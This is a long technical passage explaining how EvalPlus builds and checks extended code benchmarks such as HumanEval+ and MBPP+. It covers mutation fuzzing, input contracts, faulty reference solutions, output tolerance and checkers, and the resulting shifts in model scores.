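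Fragments can also come from program code. *Generator-Based Fuzzers with Type-Based Targeted Mutation* (2024) describes a fuzzer for Java that looks up string constants and uses types to decide which part of an input to change. For a benchmark task, the reference solution would be a natural source of such constants. If it compares its argument with "yes", that string is worth testing, and random edits would be unlikely to produce it.

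### How mutation exposes the error in task 58

Task 58 of HumanEval is to write a function that returns the sorted common elements of two lists. The conference slides by Liu and colleagues show ChatGPT's full program, which has a three-line body. The first line removes any repeats and the second sorts the result. The third converts the result to a set, which can undo the sorting and is unnecessary because the repeats are already gone.

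HumanEval+ catches the error with [6, 8, 1] as both lists. The correct answer is [1, 6, 8], but the program returns [8, 1, 6]. The numbers come out in this order because Python stores small sets in an eight-slot table, where 8 goes into slot 0, 1 into slot 1 and 6 into slot 6. A post in the mailing-list discussion *Ordering python sets* also describes this table.

Now take one of the original tests, [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], as the seed. The common elements are 2, 3 and 4, which come out in order, so the program passes. The first list already contains an 8. If ingredient reuse copies it into the second list, the program fails after a single round:

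| Second list | How it arose | Program returns | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 2, 4] | The seed | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [3, 2, 5] | Added 1 to the 4 | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [3, 2, 8] | Replaced the 4 with a reused 8 | [8, 2, 3] | [2, 3, 8] |
| [3, 2, 4, 8] | Inserted a reused 8 | [8, 2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4, 8] |

The program fails wherever the 8 goes, whether it replaces one of the three numbers or is inserted before, between or after them.

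Getting from 4 to 8 by adding 1 takes four rounds, each changing the result of the one before. If EvalPlus picked the list, rule, item and direction with equal chances, the first step would have a probability of 1 in 24, counting both replacement and insertion. Three more steps with similar odds would have to follow. The three original tests that Liu and colleagues print contain five different numbers (2, 3, 4, 5 and 8). A reuse step that picked one of these five at random and put it into one of the two lists at random would expose the error 1 time in 10. These odds are only illustrative, but they show why one rule for copying values can be more effective than many small adjustments.

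Liu and colleagues do not say whether ChatGPT wrote the input that contains [6, 8, 1] twice or mutation produced it. Separate small changes to two different lists would rarely make them identical, so either ChatGPT wrote the input or EvalPlus reused a whole list.

A larger test is not always stronger here. In current versions of CPython, the standard Python interpreter, a set moves to a table with 32 slots when it receives its fifth element. The program therefore returns the correct answer if both lists are [1, 2, 3, 4, 8]. With five common elements, only a negative number or one of at least 32 could disturb the order. PyPy, an alternative to CPython, keeps the elements of a set in the order they were added, so the program would pass every test there.

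### What small changes rarely reach

Suppose a program halves a whole number with int(n / 2) instead of the exact n // 2. The two agree for every positive n up to 2⁵³, or about 9 quadrillion, but start to differ just above that because n / 2 produces a floating-point number, which has limited precision. Adding 1 to a seed of 100 will never reach numbers that large. The suite can catch this error only if ChatGPT or the original benchmark supplied a huge number for mutation to vary or reuse.

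Some programs give correct answers but are far too slow. Small changes to an input can reveal this if the work grows quickly enough. In their slides, Liu and colleagues mention three tasks on Fibonacci-like sequences where programs failed because they used slow recursion. The usual recursive program makes 177 function calls for the 10th Fibonacci number and about 2.7 million for the 30th, since each increase of 1 in the input multiplies the work by about 1.6. Steps of 1 are enough here, especially because the fuzzing loop rejects duplicates and so has to move beyond the numbers it has already tried.

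Mutation is less likely to reveal the slowness of a program whose running time grows with the square of a list's length. The delay may not be obvious until the list has many thousands of items, and each application of the list rules adds at most one. If the four list rules are equally likely, a list grows by a quarter of an item per round on average. Most inputs are only a few rounds from a seed, so those derived from a 10-item seed will mostly have 9 to 13 items. Strings can grow faster, because repeating a whole string doubles its length. Ten doublings would turn 10 characters into 10,240, but the rules usually repeat shorter pieces and also remove some.

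**Relations between arguments.** Many tasks require two arguments to fit together. For example, a function that compares a list of guesses with a list of scores may need both lists to have the same length. As with palindromes, making only one of the two necessary changes produces an invalid input, so all descendants of a seed keep its list length unless EvalPlus changes both lists in the same round. Ingredient reuse helps when two arguments should share a value, but it helps little when their lengths must match or when a number must equal the sum of a list.

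A task may ask for an order in which to complete jobs, some of which depend on others. The input is then a graph with an arrow from each job to the ones that depend on it. The graph must be acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Such graphs are rare. With five jobs, about 2.8% of the possible sets of arrows between different jobs are acyclic, and with ten jobs, about 3 in a billion are.

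Mutation does much better than random choice at staying within the valid graphs. For example, with four jobs numbered 0 to 3 and the arrows 0 → 1, 1 → 2 and 2 → 3, there are 12 ways to change one end of one arrow by 1. Six give an arrow from a job to itself, two refer to a job that does not exist, and the other four are valid. Mutation has difficulty reaching graphs with a very different shape, such as 50 jobs with hundreds of arrows. Adding an arrow with the list rules means copying an existing one and changing it, and adding a job may require a matching change to another argument that gives the number of jobs. A program written specifically for this task could produce large acyclic graphs directly by drawing arrows only from lower-numbered jobs to higher-numbered ones.

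## Checking that mutated inputs are valid

Type-aware mutation ensures that a mutated list is still a list, but the new list may not be a valid input for the task. EvalPlus therefore checks each mutated input against the task's input contract before adding it to the seed pool. If the contract lets an invalid input through, correct programs may fail on it, and mutating it again can produce many more invalid inputs.

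### Why invalid inputs reject correct programs

Suppose a task is to return the average of the k largest numbers in a list of whole numbers. Three programmers might solve it like this:

- Program A sorts the list, takes the k largest numbers and divides their sum by k.
- Program B takes the same numbers but divides their sum by how many numbers it took.
- Program C finds and removes the largest number k times, then divides the total by k.

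All three give the same answer as long as k is at least 1 and no larger than the length of the list. The description does not say what to do if k is larger, and there the programs disagree. For the list [4, 9, 2] they return:

| k | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 5 | Error, because the list is empty |

If Program A is the reference solution, the benchmark's expected output for k = 4 is 3.75. That number comes only from the way A's author happened to write the division, and it is no better than B's 5 or C's error. B and C would still fail the test, and therefore the whole task. Liu and colleagues call such behavior undefined and consider it an unreasonable basis for judging generated code.

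A test like this also favors programs that resemble the reference solution. A model trained on the reference could reproduce it and pass, while a model that solved the problem independently might fail.

If the reference solution crashed on an invalid input, the benchmark's makers would probably notice, because there would be no output to record. They would be much more likely to miss the invalid input if the solution returned a plausible number such as 3.75.

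### How an input contract works

Each assertion in an input contract stops the run with an error if its condition is false. A contract for the averaging task could be:

```
assert type(numbers) == list
assert all(type(x) == int for x in numbers)
assert type(k) == int
assert 1 <= k <= len(numbers)
```

The seed is [4, 9, 2] with k = 3, and one round of mutation subtracts 1 from k. The new input, [4, 9, 2] with k = 2, satisfies all four assertions, so the loop adds it to the pool.

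In another round, mutation raises k from 3 to 4. The first three assertions hold, but the fourth fails because the list has only three numbers. The loop discards the input and picks another seed. Removing a number from the list while k stays at 3 would make the same assertion fail.

The first three assertions rarely reject a mutated input, because the mutation rules preserve types. They are more useful for checking the initial seeds, which ChatGPT writes as text. The fourth assertion rejects the most inputs during the loop because it checks a relation between two arguments that mutation changes separately.

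Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 HumanEval tasks. A task that accepts any list of numbers hardly needs a contract. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) later counted 92 tasks in HumanEval+ with conditions that go beyond types, so EvalPlus must have added some contracts after Liu and colleagues' paper. In 46 tasks, the conditions call functions from Python's standard library.

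### Contracts that are too loose or too strict

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) distinguishes full preconditions, which capture all of a task's input requirements, from partial ones, which capture only some. Partial preconditions are easier to write but lead to spurious bug reports. Without its fourth assertion, the averaging contract would be partial and would accept k = 4.

A contract can also be too strict. If the last line said "k < len(numbers)", the loop would reject every input that asks for the average of the whole list, and a program that failed only in that case would pass. This mistake is harder to discover than a contract that is too loose, because users can complain when a test rejects a correct program, but they don't see that a test is missing.

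Writing contracts by hand is practical for 164 tasks but not for many thousands. *COFFE* (2025), a benchmark for the speed of generated code, has a language model write the contract one assertion at a time, then inserts the assertions into the program so that it stops at the start of a run if the input is invalid. The model may overlook a condition. Benchmarks based on programming contests can instead use a validator program or check whether several known correct programs give the same output.

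### Showing the contract to the model

Liu and colleagues also suggest putting the contract in the prompt, next to the task description. For the averaging task, the prompt would then state that k never exceeds the length of the list, so the model would not have to infer how the code should handle a larger k.

The contract describes only the inputs, however. If it allows an empty list, the program must handle one, but the contract doesn't specify what the program should return. The standard EvalPlus prompt leaves the contract out, so a model normally has to infer the allowed inputs from the task description.

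*Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) has a model write a contract before any code. The contract also includes conditions on the output, and a second model call uses it to write the program. This may help the model stick to one interpretation of the task. But the contract comes from the same task description, so if the description is ambiguous, the contract may not match the interpretation the benchmark's makers intended.

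### How invalid inputs multiply

We can estimate the damage from a contract that accepts some invalid inputs by assuming the worst case, in which an invalid seed produces only invalid inputs and the contract accepts all of them. Among accepted inputs that came from a valid seed, let e be the fraction that are invalid.

Let V(m) be the expected share of valid inputs in a pool of m. The next input is valid only if the loop picks a valid seed, which has probability V(m), and the mutation keeps it valid, which has probability 1 − e. After the addition, the valid share is

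V(m + 1) = (m × V(m) + (1 − e) × V(m)) / (m + 1) = V(m) × (1 − e/(m + 1))

Starting from s valid seeds and multiplying these factors together gives approximately

V(m) ≈ exp(−e × (H(m) − H(s)))

where H is again the harmonic number. The difference H(m) − H(s) is also the average number of rounds between an input and its initial seed, which is about 3.5 for 30 seeds and 1,000 additions. With e = 2%, about 7% of the pool is therefore invalid at the end. With e = 10%, it is about 30%.

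The next table compares this with a loop that changes only the initial seeds.

| Error rate e | Expected invalid inputs with re-admission | Expected invalid inputs without it | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 1 | 63% |
| 2% | 70 | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 306 | 100 | Almost 100% |

Re-admission roughly triples the number of invalid inputs, because an average input has gone through 3.5 rounds and could have become invalid in any of them. But it does not change the chance that the suite contains at least one invalid input. Every seed is valid until the first invalid input is added, so each addition up to that point has the same chance e of being invalid with or without re-admission.

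A single invalid test can cause a correct program to be rejected, so even a contract with an error rate of 0.1% is a problem. Re-admission makes the problem worse because it produces many different invalid tests, and each one is another chance for a correct program's output to differ from the reference solution's.

The worst case is too pessimistic for some tasks. If the averaging contract lacks its fourth assertion, the loop may accept [4, 9, 2] with k = 4, but a later round can make this input valid again by lowering k or repeating a number. An invalid input is much less likely to become valid again in a task that requires palindromes, since most changes to a non-palindrome produce another non-palindrome.

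The formula also assumes that valid and invalid seeds are equally likely to produce an accepted input. A partial contract may reject some inputs made from valid seeds but none made from invalid ones. Invalid inputs would then spread faster than in the table.

### Corrections to HumanEval+

The EvalPlus changelog lists corrections to 19 of the 164 HumanEval+ tasks over four releases, mostly to contracts, inputs and reference solutions. Five of them appear in more than one release, so the first correction did not always solve the problem.

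Task 32 appears in three of them. It gives a program the coefficients of a polynomial and asks for a value of x at which the polynomial is zero. The description allows only lists with an even number of coefficients and a nonzero leading coefficient, because such a polynomial always has a real zero. Removing or repeating one coefficient makes the number odd, so the new input is always invalid, and the polynomial may have no real zero. For example, 1 + x² has three coefficients and no real zero.

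Valid inputs can also cause problems here, because very large coefficients lead to rounding errors. This may be why one EvalPlus release removed "extreme inputs" from the task. A later release corrected how EvalPlus judges answers.

HumanEval+ task 32 was still causing problems in November 2026. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) used HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to study how well AI reviewers find errors in code. Dong had to exclude task 32 and MBPP+ task 590 because their reference solutions failed the tasks' own tests in the study's setup.

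### Corrections to MBPP+

In April 2024, EvalPlus cut MBPP+ from 399 tasks to 378. According to the EvalPlus documentation, the removed tasks had wrong tests in the original MBPP, so mutation did not cause these faults. EvalPlus also improved its output checking and told users to expect pass@1 to rise by about 4 percentage points on both the original and the added tests.

Removing the 21 tasks could account for most of this increase. If a model had solved none of them, its score would rise by a factor of 399/378 (about 1.056), for example from 70% to 73.9%. The improved output check probably contributed too, and the 4 points are a rough figure for all models. MBPP+ scores from before the change are not comparable with later ones. The cut also removed a few tasks from EvalPerf, a code-speed benchmark that EvalPlus had built partly on MBPP+.

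Two months later, EvalPlus replaced the reference solutions of tasks 102, 459 and 559, but users continued to report faults. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites reports from the project's issue tracker of wrong reference solutions and tests, including one about task 459 from 2024 and one about task 102 from 2026, well after the correction.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) used both benchmarks to check whether programs labeled correct in an earlier study really were. In one case, the MBPP+ reference solution had the same defect as the program under test, so the tests could not reveal it. Farrag also found two HumanEval problems in which an example in the description contradicts the benchmark's expected value.

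A program that passes the original tests but fails the added ones may therefore still be correct. Zhang confirmed errors in about half of the programs from one training experiment that passed MBPP but failed MBPP+.

### When the description leaves the behavior open

Some failures are harder to classify because the task description does not fully specify the correct behavior. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) calls a description ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation and contradictory if some of its statements conflict. A description is incomplete if it does not define the response to every class of input, such as when it omits an edge case.

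Code that fails on an edge case can still have a clear bug even if the description does not mention that case. Liu and colleagues list handling negative numbers when checking whether a number is prime among the things that models found hardest. The description does not need to mention −7, because the definition of a prime number already excludes it.

Other cases are less clear. MBPP task 294 asks for the maximum value in a list that can contain whole numbers, decimal numbers and strings. Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the expected answer in the tests is the largest whole number. For the list [3, 4.5, "a"], the model's program would return 4.5 and the expected answer would be 3.

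Richter and Papadakis treat the benchmark's interpretation as the intended one and count the model's answer as wrong. But a model may choose the same interpretation every time because it is the more natural one, which would make the test wrong. Repeated sampling cannot settle this, since a model can be just as consistent when it misunderstands a clear description.

The researchers name 12 MBPP tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, including tasks 102 and 459, the two from the issue reports. Task 102 asks for a conversion to "camel case", which some programmers write as "pythonProgram" and others as "PythonProgram". The researchers identified these examples by hand, so the 12 tasks do not show how common such problems are.

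Dong's study gives a rough estimate of how often programs fail added tests whose expected output the task description does not determine. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two programs for each of 540 HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tasks. Of these programs, 1,020 passed the original tests, but 110 of those failed the added tests. Two language models compared the failures with the task descriptions and agreed that the description did not determine the expected output in 68 of the 110 cases. The share was higher, at 44 of 57, among programs in which three groups of AI reviewers had found no serious fault.

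These labels are uncertain. No person checked them, and one of the two raters was the AI agent that ran the study and knew its hypotheses. An earlier classification of the same 57 programs attributed 46 of the failures to edge cases missing from the visible tests. A third model labeled the description as not determining any answer for 38 of the 57 programs, but it gave the same label both times for only 7 of 11 items that it labeled twice. Some of the 44 cases may also involve a clear description that the tests contradict.

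Even so, most of the 57 failures were attributed to missing information under both ways of asking about the descriptions. The 68 disputed programs make up about 7% of those that passed the original tests, enough to matter when two models' scores are close. Disputed tests will probably account for a larger share of failures as models make fewer real errors.

Benchmark makers can avoid some disputes with a narrower contract. If the contract for task 294 banned decimal numbers, both interpretations would give the same answer, but the suite would no longer test lists that contain them. Benchmark makers can also improve the description. For the benchmark *CodeAssay* (2026), an auditor looked for behavior that the descriptions did not state, and the developers repaired each fixable task until its description was enough to solve it. Improving the description keeps the edge case in the suite but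 changes the task, so old and new scores are not comparable.

Leaving descriptions vague can also be justified, because real users often write vague requests and still expect sensible programs. But a test with a single expected output is a poor measure of how well a model handles vague requests. It rewards the model for guessing the reference solution's behavior, even if different behavior would have served the user just as well.

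## Expected outputs and comparison with a reference solution

The fuzzing loop produces inputs without expected outputs, so EvalPlus gets these by running the reference solution on each input. It then runs each generated program on the same inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones, a method called differential testing.

Running the reference solution to get expected outputs makes hundreds of tests per task practical, since nobody has to work out the answers by hand. But one bug in the reference solution can produce many wrong expected outputs. EvalPlus distributes inputs and a reference solution for each task but no expected outputs, so the tool computes them before testing. In the example run in its documentation, computing them took about 15 seconds for the whole benchmark, and testing one GPT-4 program per task then took about four seconds.

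### The comparison step by step

For most tasks, the procedure looks roughly like this:

```
for each test input:
    run the generated program within the time and memory limits
    if it crashes or exceeds a limit:
        the program fails
    if its output equals the expected output:
        go on to the next input
    if the task allows a tolerance
          and both outputs have the same type
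          and the numbers are close enough:
        go on to the next input
    otherwise the program fails
the program passes
```

By default, testing stops at the first failure, which saves time on programs that fail early.

Equality here means equality in Python. The lists [1, 6, 8] and [8, 1, 6] are different, and so are a list and a tuple with the same items. But Python treats True and 1 as equal, so a program that returns 1 where the task asks for True can pass.

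A crash on a valid input counts as a failure, as it does in *FEM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for scientific computing. This rule does not suit tasks that require the program to raise an error for certain inputs, because those inputs produce no return value to compare. The evaluator would have to record the error as the expected result or use the input contract to exclude those inputs.

### Tolerance for decimal numbers

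Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so two correct programs can return slightly different numbers if they calculate in a different order. Astral's *float-equality-comparison (RUF069)* advises against exact comparison and notes that 0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3 is false in Python.

*From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) gives an example from HumanEval task 2, which asks for the fractional part of a number. For 10.99, the reference solution returns a number that differs from 0.99 in the sixteenth decimal place. A program that took the digits after the decimal point as text would return exactly 0.99 and fail a strict comparison.

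A tolerance usually has an absolute and a relative part. NumPy, a numerical library for Python, accepts an output if

|output − expected| ≤ atol + rtol × |expected|

where atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative one. NumPy's testing function sets rtol to 0.0000001 and atol to 0 by default. If the expected value is 2 million, the output may be off by 0.2. If the expected value is 0, the relative part is also 0, so even a tiny rounding error fails unless the evaluator sets an absolute tolerance.

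The type requirement in the procedure above can still reject a close answer. If the reference returns 3.0000000000000004 and the generated program returns the integer 3, the program fails because the values are not exactly equal and their types differ. If the reference had returned exactly 3.0, 3 would have passed.

A checker that compares printed answers as text can reject correct programs. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes a contest task that asks for T divided by X and allows an error of 0.001. A model's program correctly printed the answer to ten decimal places, but an older dataset called TACO rejected it because a text comparison treats "0.5000000000" and "0.5" as different answers.

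The right tolerance depends on the task. *PerfArena* (2026), a benchmark for code speed, allows an error of 0.000001 in the numbers that two of its programs print. For a program that draws a fractal, it allows up to 16 differing bytes in the image, because programming languages round slightly differently at the fractal's edge. *Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) sets both tolerances to 0.01, which on some problems lets a program pass even if it switches to less precise 16-bit numbers. That loss of precision may be acceptable for running a neural network but not for adding up an invoice.

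### Time and memory limits

A program that never finishes would hold up the evaluation, and a very slow one may be useless in practice. EvalPlus' *Program Execution* page gives the time limit as

T = max(T_base, k × T_ref)

where T_ref is the reference solution's running time, T_base is a minimum of 1 second and k is 4. Users can change both defaults. If the reference takes 0.01 seconds, a generated program gets the minimum of 1 second. If the reference takes 0.5 seconds, the program gets 2 seconds. The memory limit is 4 GB, or less if the computer has a lower maximum.

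If the reference solution computes Fibonacci numbers with a fast loop, the time limit is 1 second. The slow recursive program described earlier makes 2.7 million function calls for the 30th number and 30 million for the 35th. On a computer that handles 10 million calls per second, these take about 0.27 and 3 seconds, so the program passes a test on 30 and fails a test on 35. On a computer four times slower, it would fail both.

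The verdict can thus depend on the machine. EvalPlus advises users with slow computers to raise T_base and k, and warns against running too many tests at once. If a slow reference solution takes 10 seconds, however, the formula gives every generated program 40 seconds, and the suite may accept programs that are far too slow.

### Defects in HumanEval's reference solutions

Liu and colleagues wrote new reference solutions for all 164 HumanEval tasks and compared them with the originals by differential testing. They found defects in 18 of the originals (11%). Ten had incorrect logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list or string, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

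One of the ten is in task 124, which asks whether a date is valid. The original solution contains this check for the months with 30 days:

```
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates "and" before "or", so it reads the condition as

```
(month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1) or day > 30
```

For 12-31-1999, the part in brackets is false because December is not in the list. But 31 is greater than 30, so the whole condition is true and the function calls the date invalid. The line rejects the 31st of all seven months that have one. The author needed brackets around the second half:

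```
month in [4,6,9,11] and (day < 1 or day > 30)
```

None of HumanEval's original tests revealed this error, but an input that EvalPlus generated did. If EvalPlus had kept the old reference, the expected output for that input would have been "invalid", so the suite would have rejected every correct program and accepted programs with the same missing brackets.

There are probably more defects than these 18. Comparing two versions reveals an error only if some input makes them disagree, so it misses any mistake that both share. The new references also needed corrections later. Version 0.3.1 of EvalPlus, from October 2024, again improved the contracts and the judging of answers in both HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and fixed an edge case in the code that recognizes decimal numbers.

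### Tasks with several right answers

Comparing a program's output with one expected output works only when there is one right answer. Suppose the task is to find an order in which to complete four jobs, numbered 0 to 3, where jobs 0 and 1 must come before job 2. Job 3 can come at any point. Eight orders are correct, but the reference solution returns only one of them, so an equality check would reject a program that returned any of the other seven.

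Sometimes it is enough to put both outputs into a standard form before comparing them. Sorting, for example, works when the order of the items does not matter. In HumanEval task 58 the order does matter, and sorting would hide the error in ChatGPT's program, which returned the right elements in the wrong order. Sorting does not help with the jobs either, because it would make every order look the same.

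A checker program instead tests whether an output has the properties that the task requires. *CodeContests+* (2025) describes a checker as a program that receives the test input, the generated program's output and the reference answer, and decides whether the output is correct. For the jobs, it could be:

```
def check(jobs, arrows, output):
    if sorted(output) != sorted(jobs):
        return False
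    for before, after in arrows:
        if output.index(before) > output.index(after):
            return False
    return True
```

The first condition requires each job to appear exactly once. Without it, the checker would accept [0, 1, 2], which leaves out job 3. The loop checks that no job comes before one it depends on.

Some checkers, unlike this one, need the reference answer. If the task is to find the shortest route between two towns, a checker can confirm that the route in the output exists and measure its length, but it needs the length of the reference route to determine whether a shorter one was possible.

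EvalPlus has a special rule for HumanEval task 32, which asks for a zero of a polynomial. For example, the polynomial x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 is zero at 1, 2 and 3. The rule puts the program's answer into the polynomial and checks that the result is close to zero, so all three answers pass.

### Checkers written by language models

A checker takes more work to write than an equality test, and large datasets need many checkers, so researchers have language models write them. In *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), a model first decides whether a task needs a checker, for example because it has several valid outputs or allows small numerical errors. If so, the model writes one and is prompted again to check the code and correct any problems.

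*AutoCode* (2025) tests its checkers before using them. A model writes 40 test cases, each with a valid input, a plausible output that may be wrong, the reference output and the verdict that a good checker should give. The model then writes three checkers, and AutoCode keeps the one that performs best on the 40 cases. This should catch ordinary programming mistakes in the checkers. However, the same model writes the verdicts and all three checkers, so they may all contain the same misinterpretation of the task.

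*CodeContests+* reports that its model-written checkers made most of their errors on problems with several solutions, and that they rejected correct answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. An overly strict checker reintroduces some of the false negatives it was meant to prevent.

### Random and stateful programs

Two correct programs that shuffle a list will usually return different orders, and so will two runs of the same program. Even if both programs start with the same random seed, their orders may differ because they may use the random numbers differently. A checker can confirm that the output contains the same items as the input, but a program that returned the list unchanged would also pass. To detect that, the evaluator has to run the program many times and check whether all orders come up about equally often. This gives only statistical evidence, and a correct program will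 occasionally fail by chance.

Other programs return outputs that depend on earlier calls. For example, a function that hands out ticket numbers might return 1 on the first call and 2 on the second. A test input for such a function has to be a sequence of calls, and both programs have to start from the same state. The evaluator also has to allow for programs that change their inputs. If one program sorts the input list in place and the next receives the same list, the second program runs on the sorted list instead of the original.

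### Behavior that the description leaves open

*MHPP* (2024) attributed 10.59% of the errors it identified on MBPP to unclear descriptions, and another 8.23% to missing constraints or incorrect test cases.

*LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) encountered this problem with programs for FORM, a symbolic algebra system. The instructions do not specify how to declare the variables, so the evaluators tried the declarations from both the reference and the generated program. They also ignored any extra results a program printed. A program based on a reasonable reading of the instructions could still fail, so the paper treats one of its scores as a lower bound on correctness.

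A checker can accept every behavior that the description permits, but someone first has to decide which behaviors those are.

### Several references, and when agreement means little

A second reference solution helps find mistakes in the first. If the two give different outputs for the same input, one of them may be wrong, the input may be invalid, or the task may have several right answers. Any of these is a reason to inspect the test before using it.

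Agreement between two reference solutions is weaker evidence. If each had an 11% chance of being defective, as in the original HumanEval, both would be defective in about 1.2% of tasks, or two of the 164, even if the defects were independent. The share would probably be higher because errors are rarely independent. Two programmers can overlook the same edge case or misread the same sentence, and language models may have learned from the same faulty code. Liu and colleagues note that different models can fail on the same tests.

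Agreement between programs is also stronger evidence that they are correct when many different outputs are possible. In the date task, the answer is either True or False, so any two programs that are wrong about the same date agree. If the output is a long list, two unrelated errors will seldom produce the same one. Agreement is weak evidence if the programs have run only on easy inputs, because even faulty programs tend to get those right.

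A second reference solution is most useful if it works differently from the first. For the shortest-route task, one program could use a fast algorithm and another could try every route. The second would be too slow for large maps, but it is easy to write correctly and unlikely to contain the same mistake as the fast algorithm. Both could still share an error if their programmers misunderstood the task in the same way, for instance by assuming that every road runs in both directions. Methods that judge code without a reference, by comparing several programs from one model, are more vulnerable to such shared errors.

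## What the added tests found, and how few of them are needed

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested programs from 26 language models on HumanEval and on HumanEval+, which averages 764.1 tests per task instead of 9.6. Nearly every model's score fell. For the worst-affected model, 23% of the programs that had passed the original tests failed the added ones.

### The HumanEval+ experiment

The 26 models include several sizes of the same model, such as CodeGen with 2, 6 and 16 billion parameters. For most of them, the researchers sampled 200 programs per task at each of four temperatures (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), or 131,200 programs per model. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The researchers also used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next word and so writes only one program per task. To limit time and cost, they tested GPT-4 only with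 greedy decoding and sampled ChatGPT only at a temperature of 0.8. For the other models, they report the best temperature for each value of k.

These are some of the greedy scores, in percent of tasks solved:

| Model | Original tests | All tests | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 13.8% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 | 6.0% |
| Code Llama 34B | 51.8 | 42.7 | 17.6% |
| CodeGen-16B | 32.9 | 26.8 | 18.5% |
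| InCoder-6.7B | 15.9 | 12.2 | 23.1% |

The drops are relative to the original score. With one program per task, the relative drop is the share of passing programs that the added tests reject. CodeGen-16B solved 54 tasks on the original tests and 44 when the added tests were included, so its score fell by 6.1 percentage points, a relative drop of 18.5%. InCoder-6.7B had the largest relative drop, losing 6 of its 26 passes. GPT-4 lost 20 tasks, more than any other model in the table, but it had passed 145 on the original tests.

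With random sampling, Liu and colleagues report relative drops of up to 19.3% for pass@1, 24.9% for pass@10 and 28.9% for pass@100. Some of their figures do not quite match their own table. In the table, InCoder-1.3B's pass@1 falls from 10.0 to 7.9, a drop of 21%, which is larger than the reported maximum of 19.3%. The 13.1% drop that the text gives for GPT-4 does not quite match the table either.

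The effect of more attempts on the drop varied by model. ChatGPT's drop shrank from 10% for k = 1 to 3% for k = 100. It usually wrote at least one correct program in 100 attempts, and then any wrong programs that passed the original tests made no difference. The drop for StableLM, the weakest model in the study, grew from 4% to 25%. It rarely wrote a correct program, so extra attempts mostly gave it more chances to pass the original tests with a wrong one.

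The added tests caught wrong programs on tasks of every difficulty. The easiest tasks were adding two numbers and finding the length of a string. The hardest included splitting a text into words under several conditions and finding the n-th prime Fibonacci number, which requires an efficient program.

Some of the rejected programs may have been correct, since early versions of HumanEval+ contained faulty tests. Correcting those tests seems to have changed GPT-4's result very little. A later example run in the EvalPlus documentation gives 88.4% on the original tests and 76.8% when the added tests are included, one more task passed than in the paper. Any unreported faults in the tests would still count against the model.

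### Did the ranking really change?

Liu and colleagues emphasize that the added tests changed the order of the models. With greedy decoding, ChatGPT fell behind WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama. Among weaker models, SantaCoder went from two tasks behind InCoder-6.7B to one task ahead, and Vicuna-7B from one task behind InCoder-1.3B to one ahead.

Differences of one or two tasks out of 164 are weak evidence about which model is better. The sampled scores are less noisy because they average over 200 programs per task, and they give a different picture:

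| Model | pass@1, original tests | pass@1, all tests | pass@100, original tests | pass@100, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.6 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 92.5 |
| ChatGPT | 69.4 | 62.5 | 94.0 | 91.1 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 61.6 | 54.5 | 94.5 | 88.9 |

The three models rank in the same order on both suites for pass@1, but for pass@100 the added tests move ChatGPT above WizardCoder-CodeLlama, the opposite of the change under greedy decoding. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ChatGPT, which was sampled at only one temperature, while the other models' scores are the best of four temperatures. The added tests clearly lowered the scores, but their effect on the order of the models depends on how the evaluator samples the programs.

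### MBPP+

EvalPlus later extended MBPP in the same way to create MBPP+. Its developers started with the 427 tasks in a hand-checked version of MBPP and kept the 399 they considered well-formed, according to the notes on the EvalPlus leaderboard. They later cut these to 378. MBPP+ has 35 times as many tests as MBPP, or roughly 105 per task instead of three.

Recent models' scores drop more from MBPP to MBPP+ than from HumanEval to HumanEval+, even though MBPP+ has far fewer tests than HumanEval+. MBPP has only three original tests per problem, compared with nine or ten in HumanEval, so more wrong programs pass the original tests and fail the added ones. MBPP's problem descriptions are also vaguer, and some reasonable programs fail its added tests.

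### Where newer models stand

The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), published in March with a new family of coding models, compares many models on both benchmarks. It also gives scores on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 94.5 | 71.2 | 64.8 | 91.7 |
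| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 96.8 | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 98.2 | 92.7 | 97.4 | 82.3 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 92.6 | 72.2 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 93.3 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 77.8 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 87.2 | 81.7 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 18.9 |

HumanEval+ can no longer separate the strongest models. The top three in the table solved 155, 153 and 152 of the 164 tasks. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, a score of 93% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The added tests also catch fewer errors than they used to. They rejected 9 of the 162 Claude Opus 4.5 solutions that had passed the original tests, or 5.6%, compared with 13.8% for GPT-4 in 2023.

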